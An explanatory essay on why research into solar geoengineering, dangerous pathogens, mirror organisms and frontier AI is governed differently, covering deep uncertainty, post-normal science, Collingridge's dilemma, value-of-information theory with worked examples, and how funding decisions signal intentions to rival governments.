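# Why some research is funded and overseen differently from ordinary science: deep uncertainty, high stakes and world-shaping technologies

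## How this research differs from ordinary science

Governments, charities and companies oversee nearly all the scientific research they fund in much the same way. A few fields are treated differently, or face calls for it, because they might lead to technologies that could change conditions for everyone on Earth, and people can't agree on how likely the different outcomes are. These fields include solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away; research on dangerous pathogens; work towards mirror organisms (hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules); and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People argue over whether some experiments in these fields should happen at all, and who besides scientists should have a say.

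### The ordinary arrangement

Ordinarily, a researcher writes a proposal, and the funder sends it to other specialists, who score it mainly on scientific merit. The highest-scoring proposals get funded. After doing the work, the researcher submits a paper to a journal, where referees look for mistakes. Publication lets other laboratories repeat the experiment or build on it. Regulation mostly comes later and applies to products. For example, a medicines regulator decides whether a pill is safe to sell, not whether a chemist should have studied a certain molecule.

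There are exceptions, such as ethics boards, which review studies on human beings before they start, and biosafety committees, which inspect laboratories. But these bodies look at how an experiment might affect people and its surroundings while it is going on. Under the US rules for research on human subjects, ethics boards are even directed to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

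All this makes sense when mistakes do little harm. A wrong result in paint chemistry wastes some money and a few years before somebody tries to repeat it and fails. The ordinary arrangement also relies heavily on the usually long gap between a result and its use, when companies run tests, regulators review the work and everyone has time to change their mind.

### Four technologies that strain it

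The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, which means releasing sulphate particles, or the gas that forms them, high in the atmosphere. The particles would spread round the globe and reflect a little sunlight, as those from Mount Pinatubo did after it erupted in 1991. They would settle out, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. Nearly all research so far has used climate models, though Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, describes growing investment in the field.

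Dangerous pathogen research includes experiments in which virologists alter a microbe to learn what would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope this will help them recognise such a strain early in nature and have a vaccine ready. The altered strain could escape, and the instructions for making it could help someone who wants to start an epidemic. An executive order of May 2025 gave the most worrying part of this work its own category in US policy, dangerous gain-of-function research.

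Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and some scientists who once worked towards it now argue against trying, because immune systems might fail to recognise it.

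Private companies fund most frontier AI research. They train the systems and sell access to them, so little changes if a public research council refuses to fund the work. The systems are also general-purpose, so the same model can help with chemistry, fiction writing and theft. This makes it hard to say beforehand which product a regulator should look at.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

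Analysts commonly use "risk" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, as Kovacic and Funtowicz put it in *Post-Normal Science*. If a car insurer's records show that one driver in a thousand has an accident costing £50,000 in a given year, the risk is £50 per driver, and the insurer can set a premium without knowing who will crash.

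Uncertainty, in the narrow sense, means having too little data to estimate a probability reliably. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in a trial and none of them suffers liver failure. The true rate could still be one in a thousand, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of no cases in a trial of that size. But everyone knows which harm they are looking for and agrees that it is bad, and a larger trial would narrow the range of plausible rates.

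Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. Stratospheric aerosol injection is an example. Climate models consistently project that it would lower the average global temperature, but their results differ on regional rainfall, stratospheric heating and ozone. According to *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025), much of this difference arises because particles form and clump together at scales far smaller than a model's grid, so each modelling group has to approximate the process in its own way. Better measurements could improve those approximations, but they could not settle who would control the programme, what a country would do if its monsoon failed two years after the programme began, or how to weigh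 cooler cities in one place against poorer harvests in another.

The expected loss from a choice is p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …, where each p is the probability of an outcome and each L is the loss it brings. The insurer knows every term. The drug company has to estimate a range for one of the probabilities. For solar geoengineering, nobody can be sure the list of outcomes is complete, and the size of some losses depends on whose loss it is. The models give similar results for average temperature, so deep uncertainty is not total ignorance, but it leaves no single sum that everybody would accept. It also makes it harder to rely on the usual estimates of the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before deciding.

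### The diagram of Funtowicz and Ravetz

This research differs from ordinary science both in how uncertain it is and in how much people stand to gain or lose from it. Uncertainty alone doesn't set it apart, since cosmology is also very uncertain and few people are troubled by that. *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) combines uncertainty and stakes in a diagram that has become a standard reference in debates about science and policy.

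The horizontal axis shows "systems uncertainties", which concern how well anyone can understand or manage a whole complicated situation, rather than establish a single fact. The vertical axis shows "decision stakes", which cover who could gain or lose what from the decisions that the research informs. Funtowicz and Ravetz include moral commitments in these stakes, as well as costs and benefits. Curved lines around the corner where both are low divide the space into three zones.

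Curiosity-driven research sits in the corner of the diagram. Next to it is applied science, where the results serve a straightforward purpose and standard techniques and statistics can handle the uncertainty. Professional consultancy, such as the work of surgeons and senior engineers, is further out. The reliability of the theory is itself in question there, so practitioners have to use judgement, and a mistake can end a career. Funtowicz and Ravetz think it is as unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to reach the same conclusions about a complex plant as it is to expect two architects to design the same building from one brief.

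Everything beyond that is post-normal science. The name plays on "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. A problem is post-normal if uncertainty borders on ignorance or if the parties want conflicting things. Either condition is enough, but in the typical case "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The main example is sea-level rise. Every link in the chain from human activity to flooded harbours is uncertain, yet cities need so long to rebuild or move that waiting for all the facts would also be imprudent.

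Ordinary peer review works poorly when uncertainty is deep and the stakes are high. Much of the evidence comes from computer models that nobody can test against the future they describe. The inputs may be experts' guesses, and the only check on the output may be another model with the same weakness. Funtowicz and Ravetz quote the statistician J. C. Bailar as saying that, on big environmental questions, the random variation that p-values measure is small compared with other possible sources of error. A referee can therefore check every calculation in a paper and still miss its most important problems.

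Someone must also decide whether a process counts as safe until it is shown to be dangerous, or dangerous until it is shown to be safe. Where the burden of proof falls may determine what a study appears to show, but a specialist in atmospheric chemistry has no special competence to decide it. The problem is worse for new technologies, because nobody can prove that a risk is absent. *Risk Assessment of Emerging Technologies and Post-Normal Science* (2011) treats this as a difficulty built into risk assessment.

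Funtowicz and Ravetz's remedy is an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in the issue helps check the science. These people contribute knowledge as well as opinions. Residents may know that an average pollution reading hides dangerous peaks, or may notice something the experts haven't. Local people, for example, first spotted the pattern of vague symptoms that doctors later named Lyme disease. Kovacic and Biggeri (2023), in *Post-normal science 30 years on*, describe a more deliberate case, a study of industrial pollution and illness in the Serchio valley in Tuscany. Before the study ended, the researchers and residents had to agree on how they would interpret the possible results and what policies might follow, a kind of quality control that journal referees don't provide. This was necessary because residents suspected that the authorities would bend the findings to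 suit decisions already made.

An obvious objection is that the scheme has no good way of keeping bad science out. If quality depends on dialogue among everyone affected, a well-organised group with a false belief seems to have as strong a claim to take part as a town that has found a real disease. Critics have called the whole approach relativism. Kovacic and Funtowicz reply that it keeps the idea of truth. They claim only that a complicated problem needs several kinds of knowledge, which does not imply that every opinion is equally sound. The original paper also leaves scientists' technical expertise in place within their own fields.

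That answers the philosophical charge fairly well but not the practical one, as Ravetz has more or less said. In an undated note for InSIS, an Oxford institute that studies science and society, he asked how anyone would tell real science by good citizens from pseudo-science by populists, and called the original framework inadequate for such problems. Kovacic and Biggeri report further complaints from sympathetic researchers that powerful members can dominate an extended peer community and make the status quo look democratic, and that the notion is too generic to specify who should do what. The number of people involved is also a problem for technologies that would affect the whole planet. A researcher can meet residents of the Serchio valley, but everyone on Earth has a stake in the stratosphere.

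It therefore seems best to use the diagram to identify the problem and to be more cautious about the proposed remedy. Some institutions have tried the remedy anyway. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency suffered a scandal in 1999 over its handling of uncertainty. In *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency*, Petersen, Cath and colleagues (2011) describe how the agency introduced guidance on reporting uncertainty in 2003 and on involving stakeholders in 2007.

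### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for the facts before regulating research can make the resulting technology harder to control, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could steer or stop it cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

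Leaded petrol shows how long it can take to remove a harmful technology once it is widely used. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, refiners and car makers built around it, and the last country to stop selling it for cars, Algeria, did so only in 2021. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that agreement on the danger came before the evidence was conclusive. Waiting for proof would have delayed its removal even further.

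Research can become entrenched on a smaller scale long before there is anything to sell. Lock-in happens when money, careers and institutions build up around a technology until stopping becomes difficult, and it can start with a grant programme. The risk of early lock-in is the main reason for wanting some oversight at the research stage, where ordinary science has little.

But regulating early is also risky, because rules made in ignorance may block something useful to guard against a danger that doesn't exist. Molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and from 1976 worked under strict US guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health relaxed within a few years as the feared hazards looked increasingly unlikely. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. That advice is sensible, but it helps little where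 the first serious mistake might be permanent, such as releasing a self-replicating organism into the soil.

### Harm with and without a misuser

The best-known reason for treating some research differently is that someone might misuse it. Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. For example, a laboratory might work out which mutations would help a flu virus pass between mammals so that health agencies can watch for them, and a terrorist or hostile government might then follow the published method to cause harm. Because the harm depends on someone misusing the research, precautions aim to keep the knowledge or material away from such people by vetting staff, locking up samples and sometimes withholding details from publication.

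Other harms need no villain. Dual-use-like research can do damage because others rely on it, react to it or use its result unwisely, all with respectable motives. A government might put off cutting emissions because a way of cooling the planet seems to be on its way. A rival country might see a research programme, suspect a plan to deploy, and start its own. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* sets out the worry about "normalization", in which studying solar geoengineering alongside other responses to climate change makes its use more likely even if the evidence doesn't support it. (An accidental leak from a laboratory needs no villain either, but that is a matter of physical safety, and ordinary oversight already deals with it, well or badly.)

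Research can provoke public opposition even when the experiment itself poses little physical danger. In 2012, the scientists leading a British geoengineering project called off a small test that would only have sprayed ordinary water, amid public protest and a dispute over patents. People objected to where the research might lead and to who was deciding.

The line between the two sorts of harm is blurry. O'Loughlin and Visioni discuss a 2025 letter to *The Guardian* in which the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann warned that even small trials might develop a technology which "somebody else" would then use on a large scale. That could be a reckless leader or, equally, a frightened one who wants to spare his country another lethal summer. O'Loughlin and Visioni answer that the letter obscures the narrower purpose of such experiments, which is to improve particular parts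 of climate models. They are right about the purpose, but other people can still use the results for something else.

The distinction matters because precautions against one kind of harm can worsen the other. Secrecy may keep a recipe from a terrorist, but secrecy about solar geoengineering would probably make rival governments more suspicious, because they would have to guess the programme's purpose.

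### A difference of kind or of degree?

Considered one factor at a time, this research seems to differ from ordinary science in degree. Uncertainty and stakes both range from low to high. Funtowicz and Ravetz place Galileo's astronomy and Darwin's *Origin of Species* high on both scales, so research of this kind is not new. An issue's position on these scales also changes as evidence comes in. And any grant is some evidence of its funder's intentions, though people read little into a grant for paint research.

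Greater uncertainty and higher stakes amount to a difference in kind when people can't learn before they decide. Ordinary oversight assumes that they can, with time to correct mistakes in between. But funding research may change what other governments do before there is any result, and making a pathogen or a mirror organism in order to study it may already create the danger. For solar geoengineering, O'Loughlin and Visioni concede that small experiments can't resolve most of the large-scale uncertainties about the climate, so a decision to deploy would itself be partly an experiment on everyone.

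When researchers can't learn about something without also acting on the world, a funder can't simply score the proposal on merit and leave the consequences to a later regulator. But not every project in an alarming field is like this. Chemists study short mirror-image proteins as possible drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The ordinary rules suit that work well, because the molecules can't reproduce and a failure means only that a drug didn't work.

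## When learning more can leave people worse off

Learning more can leave people worse off when more than one person is making decisions. Supporters of research into a risky technology often argue that research exists to reduce uncertainty, so uncertainty "cannot stand alone as an argument against research", as *Toward a Responsible Solar Geoengineering Research Program* puts it in Issues in Science and Technology. A well-known theorem supports them by proving that free information never lowers the expected result of a rational person who decides alone. But governments and laboratories don't decide alone, so they don't have that guarantee.

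### Why free information never hurts a single decider

Suppose a woman has to choose between several acts, and how well each turns out depends on facts she doesn't know. She can choose now or look at some free evidence first. If she looks, she can still do what she would have done anyway, and on average that act will turn out as well as she expected before looking. She will switch only if the evidence makes another act seem better. So looking can't lower her expected result, and will raise it if the evidence might change her mind.

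In symbols, P(e) is the probability of seeing evidence e, and EU(a|e) is the expected utility (a number for how good the outcome is by her own lights) of act a once she has seen it. Then

Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a|e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a|e),

where both sums run over everything she might see. On the left she picks the best act separately for each piece of evidence. On the right she must pick one act and stick to it. The gap between the two sides is the value of information.

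The statistician I. J. Good usually gets the credit for this result, for a short paper of 1967. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage with the same result in 1954 and extends it to evidence that shifts someone's probabilities without making anything certain, as most research does. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, had proved it earlier in a note unpublished in his lifetime, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found a neglected forerunner from 1931. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved a related theorem that if one source of information is just a noisier version of another, every decision-maker, whatever their aims, can expect to do at least as well with the clearer source.

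The guarantee covers expected results only. A sound trial can still make a harmful drug look safe by bad luck.

### Where the assumptions fail

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general conclusion "clearly false" because it holds only under certain assumptions. One is that looking at the evidence doesn't change the facts on which success depends. Another is that the person who learns is also the person who acts, with the same aims as before. Research on world-shaping technologies can violate both assumptions.

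The value of information can depend on how other people react to it. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes an imaginary community whose members all own the same claims on next year's corn, 200 units each in a good season and 80 in a bad one. Someone who secretly learned that the season would be good could sell his worthless bad-season claims, buy more good-season claims, and end up with about 333 units. But if everyone heard the news at once, prices would adjust and everyone would eat what they would have eaten anyway. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay a good deal to have it privately. A public forecast becomes useful to the community once people can change what they produce.

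Public information can also do harm, an outcome economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose one farmer's field yields 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, and another's does the opposite. Before the season, both would gladly agree to split the crop, so that each was sure of 50 sacks. If a perfect forecast comes out before they make that deal, the one with a good year ahead will refuse and the other will go hungry. Before the forecast, neither knows which he will be, so both would prefer not to have one.

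The economist Daniel Heyen applies similar reasoning to solar geoengineering in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Governance of the Deployment of Solar Geoengineering* (2018). While nobody knows which countries would become drier, every government has some reason to negotiate fair rules, because its own country might be one of them. If research identified the likely winners, they would have less need to bargain. Heyen also argues that uncertainty may restrain a "free driver", a country so eager for cooling that it would act alone and overdo it. Such a country might hold back while it was unsure what side effects it would suffer. But the effect of research depends on the findings, since a study showing that the free driver's own harvests would fail should restrain it much better than doubt does.

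Aims may also change between learning something and acting on it. A recovering gambler might prefer not to hear the odds because he doesn't trust himself not to bet later. Likewise, a cautious government may pay for a study and then lose an election to a party that wants the technology for other reasons. Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) gives one possible reason, which is to mask climate damage just enough to justify exploiting fossil fuels for geopolitical advantage.

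Finally, findings can reach people who misuse them, which is the worry about dual-use research. Good's theorem applies to a terrorist as much as to a health agency. Both can expect the same published method to help them achieve their own goals, and everyone else may be worse off overall.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can combine these effects. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that using it yields +100 if it is safe, −200 if it is unsafe, and 0 if it isn't used. Using it without knowing whether it is safe has an expected result of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so without research nobody uses it and the result is 0.

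Perfect research would reveal whether the technology is safe. A single rational decider would then use it if it was safe, gaining 100, and leave it alone otherwise. The expected result is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = +50, so the research is worth 50, and it can't do harm.

Now add other people. Some of them relax their efforts to prevent the problem that the technology would treat, and this costs 20 whatever the research finds. (How far people really do this is a matter of dispute.) There is also a chance, q, that someone uses the technology although it proved unsafe. They might distrust the finding, or be desperate, or care only about their own country. The technology is unsafe half the time and the damage is then 200, so the expected cost is 0.5 × q × 200 = 100q. The value of the research is now

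50 − 20 − 100q = 30 − 100q.

If q is 0.1, the research is worth +20. At 0.3 it is worth nothing, and at 0.5 it is worth −20, even though it is free, perfectly accurate and done with good intentions.

The number of possible users matters a lot. If each of seven governments independently has a 5% chance of using the technology after a bad result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 0.30. That is enough to cancel the whole value of the research. Safeguards can therefore be worth almost as much as knowledge. Reducing q from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 40, compared with 50 for perfect research in a world without these problems.

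Defenders of research have a good reply. The sum assumes that nobody would use the technology without research, which may be too hopeful. *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it*, a 2023 editorial, argues that worsening climate damage could push governments into rash decisions, so that careful study is safer than "wilful ignorance". Suppose, then, that without research someone would use the technology blindly with probability r. The expected result without research is no longer 0 but −50r. If research prevents the blind use, its value rises by that amount:

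30 − 100q + 50r.

When r is 0.4, research breaks even at a q of 0.5, where before it was worth −20.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that research would prevent blind use. A leader reckless enough to use an untested technology may well ignore a warning about it. Suppose he would use it with probability r whatever the research showed, and nobody else would misuse it. Then q equals r, and the value is 30 − 50r, which stays positive until r reaches 0.6. Research is less useful because it can't influence him, but he is just as dangerous without it. Opponents of research should worry more about people who would use the technology only if research brought it within their reach.

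### Choosing when nobody agrees on q

If everyone accepted one estimate of q, the formula would settle the question. But q depends on how future leaders will behave under pressure, and no experiment can measure that. Suppose r is 0 and people know only that q is either 0.1 or 0.5, with no agreed probability for either.

One rule for such cases is minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice in hindsight would have yielded. The rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

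| Choice | Result and regret if q = 0.1 | Result and regret if q = 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the research | +20, regret 0 | −20, regret 20 | 20 |
| Refuse | 0, regret 20 | 0, regret 0 | 20 |

Funding and refusing tie, but a small change in the assumptions breaks the tie. If r is 0.1, funding is worth +25 or −15, so its largest regret is 15, compared with 25 for refusing, and the rule selects funding. If r stays at 0 but someone insists that q could be as high as 0.7, funding might lose 40, and the rule selects refusal. The answer therefore depends on which possibilities people agree to consider, and under deep uncertainty they may not agree.

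Someone who instead looks only at the worst case will refuse, since refusing can't yield less than 0 here. Heyen reports that decision theorists have no agreed rule for risks that are hard to quantify, and that their dispute mirrors the one between supporters of cost-benefit analysis and supporters of precaution. Zeckhauser and Wagner (2019), in *Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, argue against reflexive caution and for giving harm from acting the same weight as harm from failing to act. Minimax regret does that, which is an advantage over looking only at the worst case, but it still can't supply the value of q.

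### An estimate in trillions of dollars

In *The value of information about solar geoengineering and the two-sided cost of bias*, Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022) tried to measure the benefit of research with real climate and economic data. They used an extended version of DICE, a standard model that combines simple models of the climate and the world economy. In the model, a single imaginary planner tries to make the world as well off as possible by choosing how much to cut emissions, how much carbon dioxide to remove from the air and how much solar geoengineering to use.

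The planner doesn't know how well solar geoengineering would work. The model represents its effectiveness by the angle between two patterns of regional climate change, one caused by greenhouse gases and the other by reflecting sunlight. At 0° the second pattern exactly cancels the first. As the angle grows, solar geoengineering makes the climate worse in some places while improving it in others. Harding and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to climate model results, deliberately making it wider and more pessimistic than those results justified, and reduced it to five cases. Solar geoengineering could remove 99% of global climate damage in the best case and 45% in the worst.

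They then compared a planner who learns the true case with one who never does, counting consumption from 2020 to 2200 and discounting it at 3% a year. Perfect knowledge in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion, but perfect knowledge in 2120 only about $5 trillion, because the planner would already have made many irreversible decisions. Research that removed a third of the uncertainty by 2030 would be worth around $4.5 trillion, mostly from reduced climate damage rather than cheaper emissions cuts. A research programme might cost about $2 billion, so the benefit would far exceed the cost even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of three.

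For comparison, Harding and colleagues ran the same calculation for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Knowing it perfectly in 2020 would have been worth around $18 trillion if solar geoengineering were not an option, and around $6 trillion if it were.

They also modeled a planner who is wrong and never finds out. Believing that solar geoengineering works perfectly (an angle of 0°) when the true angle is 45° cost about $115 trillion, because the planner cut emissions too little and the climate damage was severe. The opposite mistake cost about $95 trillion. In another test, the planner was both biased and uncertain but learned the truth in 2050. Overconfidence then cost at most $1.9 trillion, while a worldwide ban on use until 2050 cost about $10 trillion.

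The model's ban stops anyone from using solar geoengineering but not from studying it, and perfect knowledge arrives in 2050 either way, so that last comparison isn't a case against pausing research. Overconfidence also seems to do fairly little harm in the model, partly because solar geoengineering works well in most of the five cases.

In terms of the worked example, Harding and colleagues estimate the +50 much more carefully than the −20 or the 100q. They treat reduced effort and lock-in as forms of overconfidence, which is reasonable, but they set the amount of overconfidence by hand. Nothing in the model makes a research programme increase it, although many opponents fear that it would. The model has no rival governments, so nobody can use the technology against the planner's wishes. It accounts for direct harms such as ozone loss and air pollution, but Harding and colleagues treat the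 size of these harms as known because varying it changed the best policy little.

Some models assume that knowledge arrives from outside, on a set date. *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* (Kelly, Heutel and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a model in which using solar geoengineering is a way of learning how well it works. If the most useful evidence comes only from use, a funder can't simply pay for research to get that evidence before deciding whether to use the technology.

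Harding and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that their analysis can't settle whether a research programme is wise, and that better knowledge could leave people worse off in a world of many actors. Their result is still useful because it shows that the harms caused by research would have to be very large to outweigh the benefits, if the benefits are anywhere near the model's estimate, but it can't show that the harms are smaller than that.

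### Research decisions across generations

In *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management*, Quaas, Quaas and colleagues (2017) looked for circumstances in which refusing free research would be rational. Their model has three generations. The first decides whether to study solar geoengineering. The second decides how much to spend on cutting emissions, and can do the research itself if the first didn't. The third finds out whether climate change is severe and, if so, decides whether to use solar geoengineering. The research is "open-ended", meaning it may show the technology to be safe or harmful.

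If the second generation learns that solar geoengineering is safe, it cuts emissions less than it would without that knowledge. Severe climate change then becomes more likely, and so does use of the technology, which Quaas and colleagues call a "slippery slope". Both effects are familiar fears. If the second generation learns that the technology is harmful, it cuts emissions more. Whether research leads to smaller emissions cuts on average depends on how quickly further spending lowers the risk of severe climate change. Neither feared effect makes research a mistake by itself, since it may be sensible to use a remedy more often once people know it is safe.

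Refusing free research is rational in this model only if two conditions both hold. One is hyperbolic discounting, which here means the first generation discounts the second heavily but draws little distinction between the second and the third. The second generation then discounts the third heavily, so it cuts emissions less than the first would have wished. Quaas and colleagues illustrate this with discount rates of 2% and 0.1% a year. Over a generation of 30 years, the 2% rate shrinks a future loss to 55% of its size, while the 0.1% rate shrinks it to 97%.

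Those two factors are enough to show how ignorance can help. In the simplest version of the model, the second generation either prevents severe climate change entirely or does nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that prevention costs 50 and severe climate change does damage of 200. Suppose also that solar geoengineering is equally likely to prove safe or harmful, and that if safe it would reduce the damage to 80.

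Without early research, the second generation expects the third to suffer damage of 140 on average. It counts this as 0.55 × 140 = 77, which is more than the 50 that prevention costs, so it pays for prevention. If it learns that solar geoengineering is safe, it counts the remaining damage as 0.55 × 80 = 44 and does nothing. The first generation would count the same damage as 0.97 × 80, or about 78, and would much rather the second had paid the 50. If the second generation learns that the technology is harmful, it still pays for prevention. For the first generation, the average cost is therefore 50 without research and about 64 with it.

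The other condition is that people must not respond too strongly to bad news. If p(A) is the probability of severe climate change after spending A on emissions cuts, then absolute prudence, −p‴(A)/p″(A), must be smaller than absolute risk aversion, −p″(A)/p′(A). When prudence is high, people respond to a finding that solar geoengineering is harmful by cutting emissions so much that research reduces expected climate damage overall, so refusing the research makes no sense. With the form of p(A) that Quaas and colleagues use for most of their examples, the condition holds only if enough spending could reduce the risk of severe climate change to zero.

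Quaas and colleagues point out that a government could arrive at hyperbolic discounting simply by averaging the views of a patient citizen and an impatient one, each of whom is perfectly consistent. Co-author Wilfried Rickels nevertheless leans towards research. In the Kiel Institute for the World Economy's *Climate change restrictions in research can be rational under specific conditions*, he says the study gives no definite answer, but that he personally favours consistent decisions and regards prudence as a virtue.

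The model also gives some support to the defenders' reply. If the second generation does no research and the third is willing to use solar geoengineering untested, early research can make the technology less likely to be used, especially if it would probably be harmful.

The model leaves out conflict within a generation. Each generation acts as a single decider, all three would make the same choice about using the technology in the same circumstances, and none uses it after research has shown it to be harmful. In the worked example, that amounts to setting q at zero. The two conditions therefore aren't a general test for refusing research, because they don't cover its effects on rivals or reckless users. Quaas and colleagues show that refusal can be rational even without such people, and that the possibility of smaller emissions cuts isn't enough on its own to justify refusing research.

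## What a funding decision tells other governments

Quaas and colleagues left rival governments out of their model. When a government funds research into a world-shaping technology, other governments may act on what they think the decision means, long before the research produces any results. The decision is then a signal, an action that changes what observers believe about the actor's intentions. A government can send a signal without meaning to, and observers can misread it.

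### How observers infer a motive

Suppose country A announces a research programme on stratospheric aerosol injection. Country B can see the budget and perhaps a list of projects, but not the motive. A may be hedging against a situation it hopes to avoid, such as a climate emergency or another country using the technology, or it may intend to use the technology itself. The early work looks much the same either way, because both motives require climate models and measurements of particles. B therefore has to estimate how much more likely a government is to fund such work if it plans to use the technology than if it doesn't.

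Some invented numbers show how this works. B starts out believing there is a 10% chance that A intends to use the technology. It thinks that a government with that intention would openly fund research 90% of the time, and that any other government would do so 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the announcement raises B's estimate to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

Suppose a programme of its own would cost B 1 and save it a loss of 5 if A goes ahead. B should then start one whenever it thinks the chance that A will go ahead is above 1/5, or 20%, so a rise in its estimate from 10% to 25% is enough to make it act. A sees B's programme and makes the same calculation about B. Both countries can end up with programmes although neither wanted to use the technology. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, because what one state does for its own safety makes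 others feel less safe.

B could also respond by demanding a treaty, or by doing less about a shared problem that it thinks A has given up on. In each case, how strongly B reacts depends on the gap between the 90% and the 30%. If governments without plans funded research as often as governments with them, B would learn nothing from the announcement.

### What makes the signal stronger or weaker

Other governments can infer more about a government's intentions from spending that would be unlikely if its motives were innocent. A government might spend a few million pounds on climate modelling out of curiosity, but a fleet of aircraft that could carry sulphur 20 kilometres up would be hard to explain unless it was preparing to use them.

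Secrecy usually makes observers more suspicious once they notice it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. Spies were giving Stalin more direct evidence, so the letter may not have mattered much. But openness can provoke opposition at home. Public opposition stopped a preliminary geoengineering test in Sweden in 2021 (Sikorsky and Ellison, *Managing the Security Risks of Geoengineering*, 2025). David Keith, one of the scientists behind the test, said afterwards that he wouldn't be as open next time.

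The choice of funder can also affect how other governments see research. The US Defense Department helped Ukraine upgrade public-health laboratories, partly to secure dangerous germs left over from Soviet times. In 2022 Russia alleged that these laboratories were doing weapons work and asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. The allegation looks more like propaganda than an honest mistake, though Russia would have had less to point to if a health department had paid. Even so, a civilian funder may not reassure everyone. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) cites interviews in which national security professionals compared the technology to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Geoengineering researchers often say that nobody could use it as a weapon because nobody could aim it, but those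 weapons are also hard to confine to a target.

A public promise not to use a technology is weak evidence, because a government that planned to use it could make the same promise. The promise is more convincing if it would be hard to break, for example because parliament would have to repeal a law. Shared control can be better still, since a partner with a veto doesn't need to trust the funder's motives. However, partners who help run a programme also learn how to run one.

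Refusing to fund research is also a signal. If A had announced nothing, B would have lowered its estimate from 10% to below 2%, assuming A wouldn't hide a programme. If a government with plans would hide them half the time, silence lowers B's estimate only to about 7%. An open programme then raises it only to about 16%, which is too low to make B respond. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. His decision helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its programme. Some former participants in the Soviet programme say they assumed the Americans had merely hidden theirs.

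### British money for solar geoengineering

The British government says it doesn't favour using solar geoengineering, but British public bodies are among the largest funders of research on it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to back ambitious projects, announced its funding in September 2024. Its programme is worth £56.8 million, according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), and includes five small outdoor experiments. In April 2025 the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), the country's main public funder of environmental science, added £10 million for four projects. None of the four involves outdoor experiments, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Geoengineering* (2025).

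The UK government opposes the deployment of solar radiation modification, has no plans for it and supports responsible research into the risks, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology briefing for MPs. In May 2026 a minister repeated this position in an answer about one of ARIA's projects and described ARIA as an independent research body. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026) reproduces the answer.

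Most features of the British programme should weaken the signal. The funders are civilian, the projects are public, and ARIA pays for work in other countries as well as in Britain. ARIA's independence is harder to interpret. Ministers didn't choose the projects, so the projects reveal little about ministers' intentions, but a suspicious foreign government may not believe that a state agency is independent. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives such a government another reason for doubt. The government's statement also doesn't bind future governments.

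The size of the British share depends on who is counting. In *Who Funds and Who Pays*, Sanborn and Sapinski (2026) searched for payments of any kind to solar geoengineering work between 2020 and 2025. They found the amounts of fewer than half of the payments, and think the real total is at least three to four times higher than what they could document. SRM360, a media site about solar geoengineering, counted only funds it could verify (Taipei Times, 2025).

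| Count | Period | Total | By type of funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | 2007–2025 | about $340 million | about half public, half private |
| SRM360, in Taipei Times | to the end of 2024 | $191.7 million | – |
| Sanborn and Sapinski | 2020–2025 | over $128 million | over $55 million from ARIA alone |

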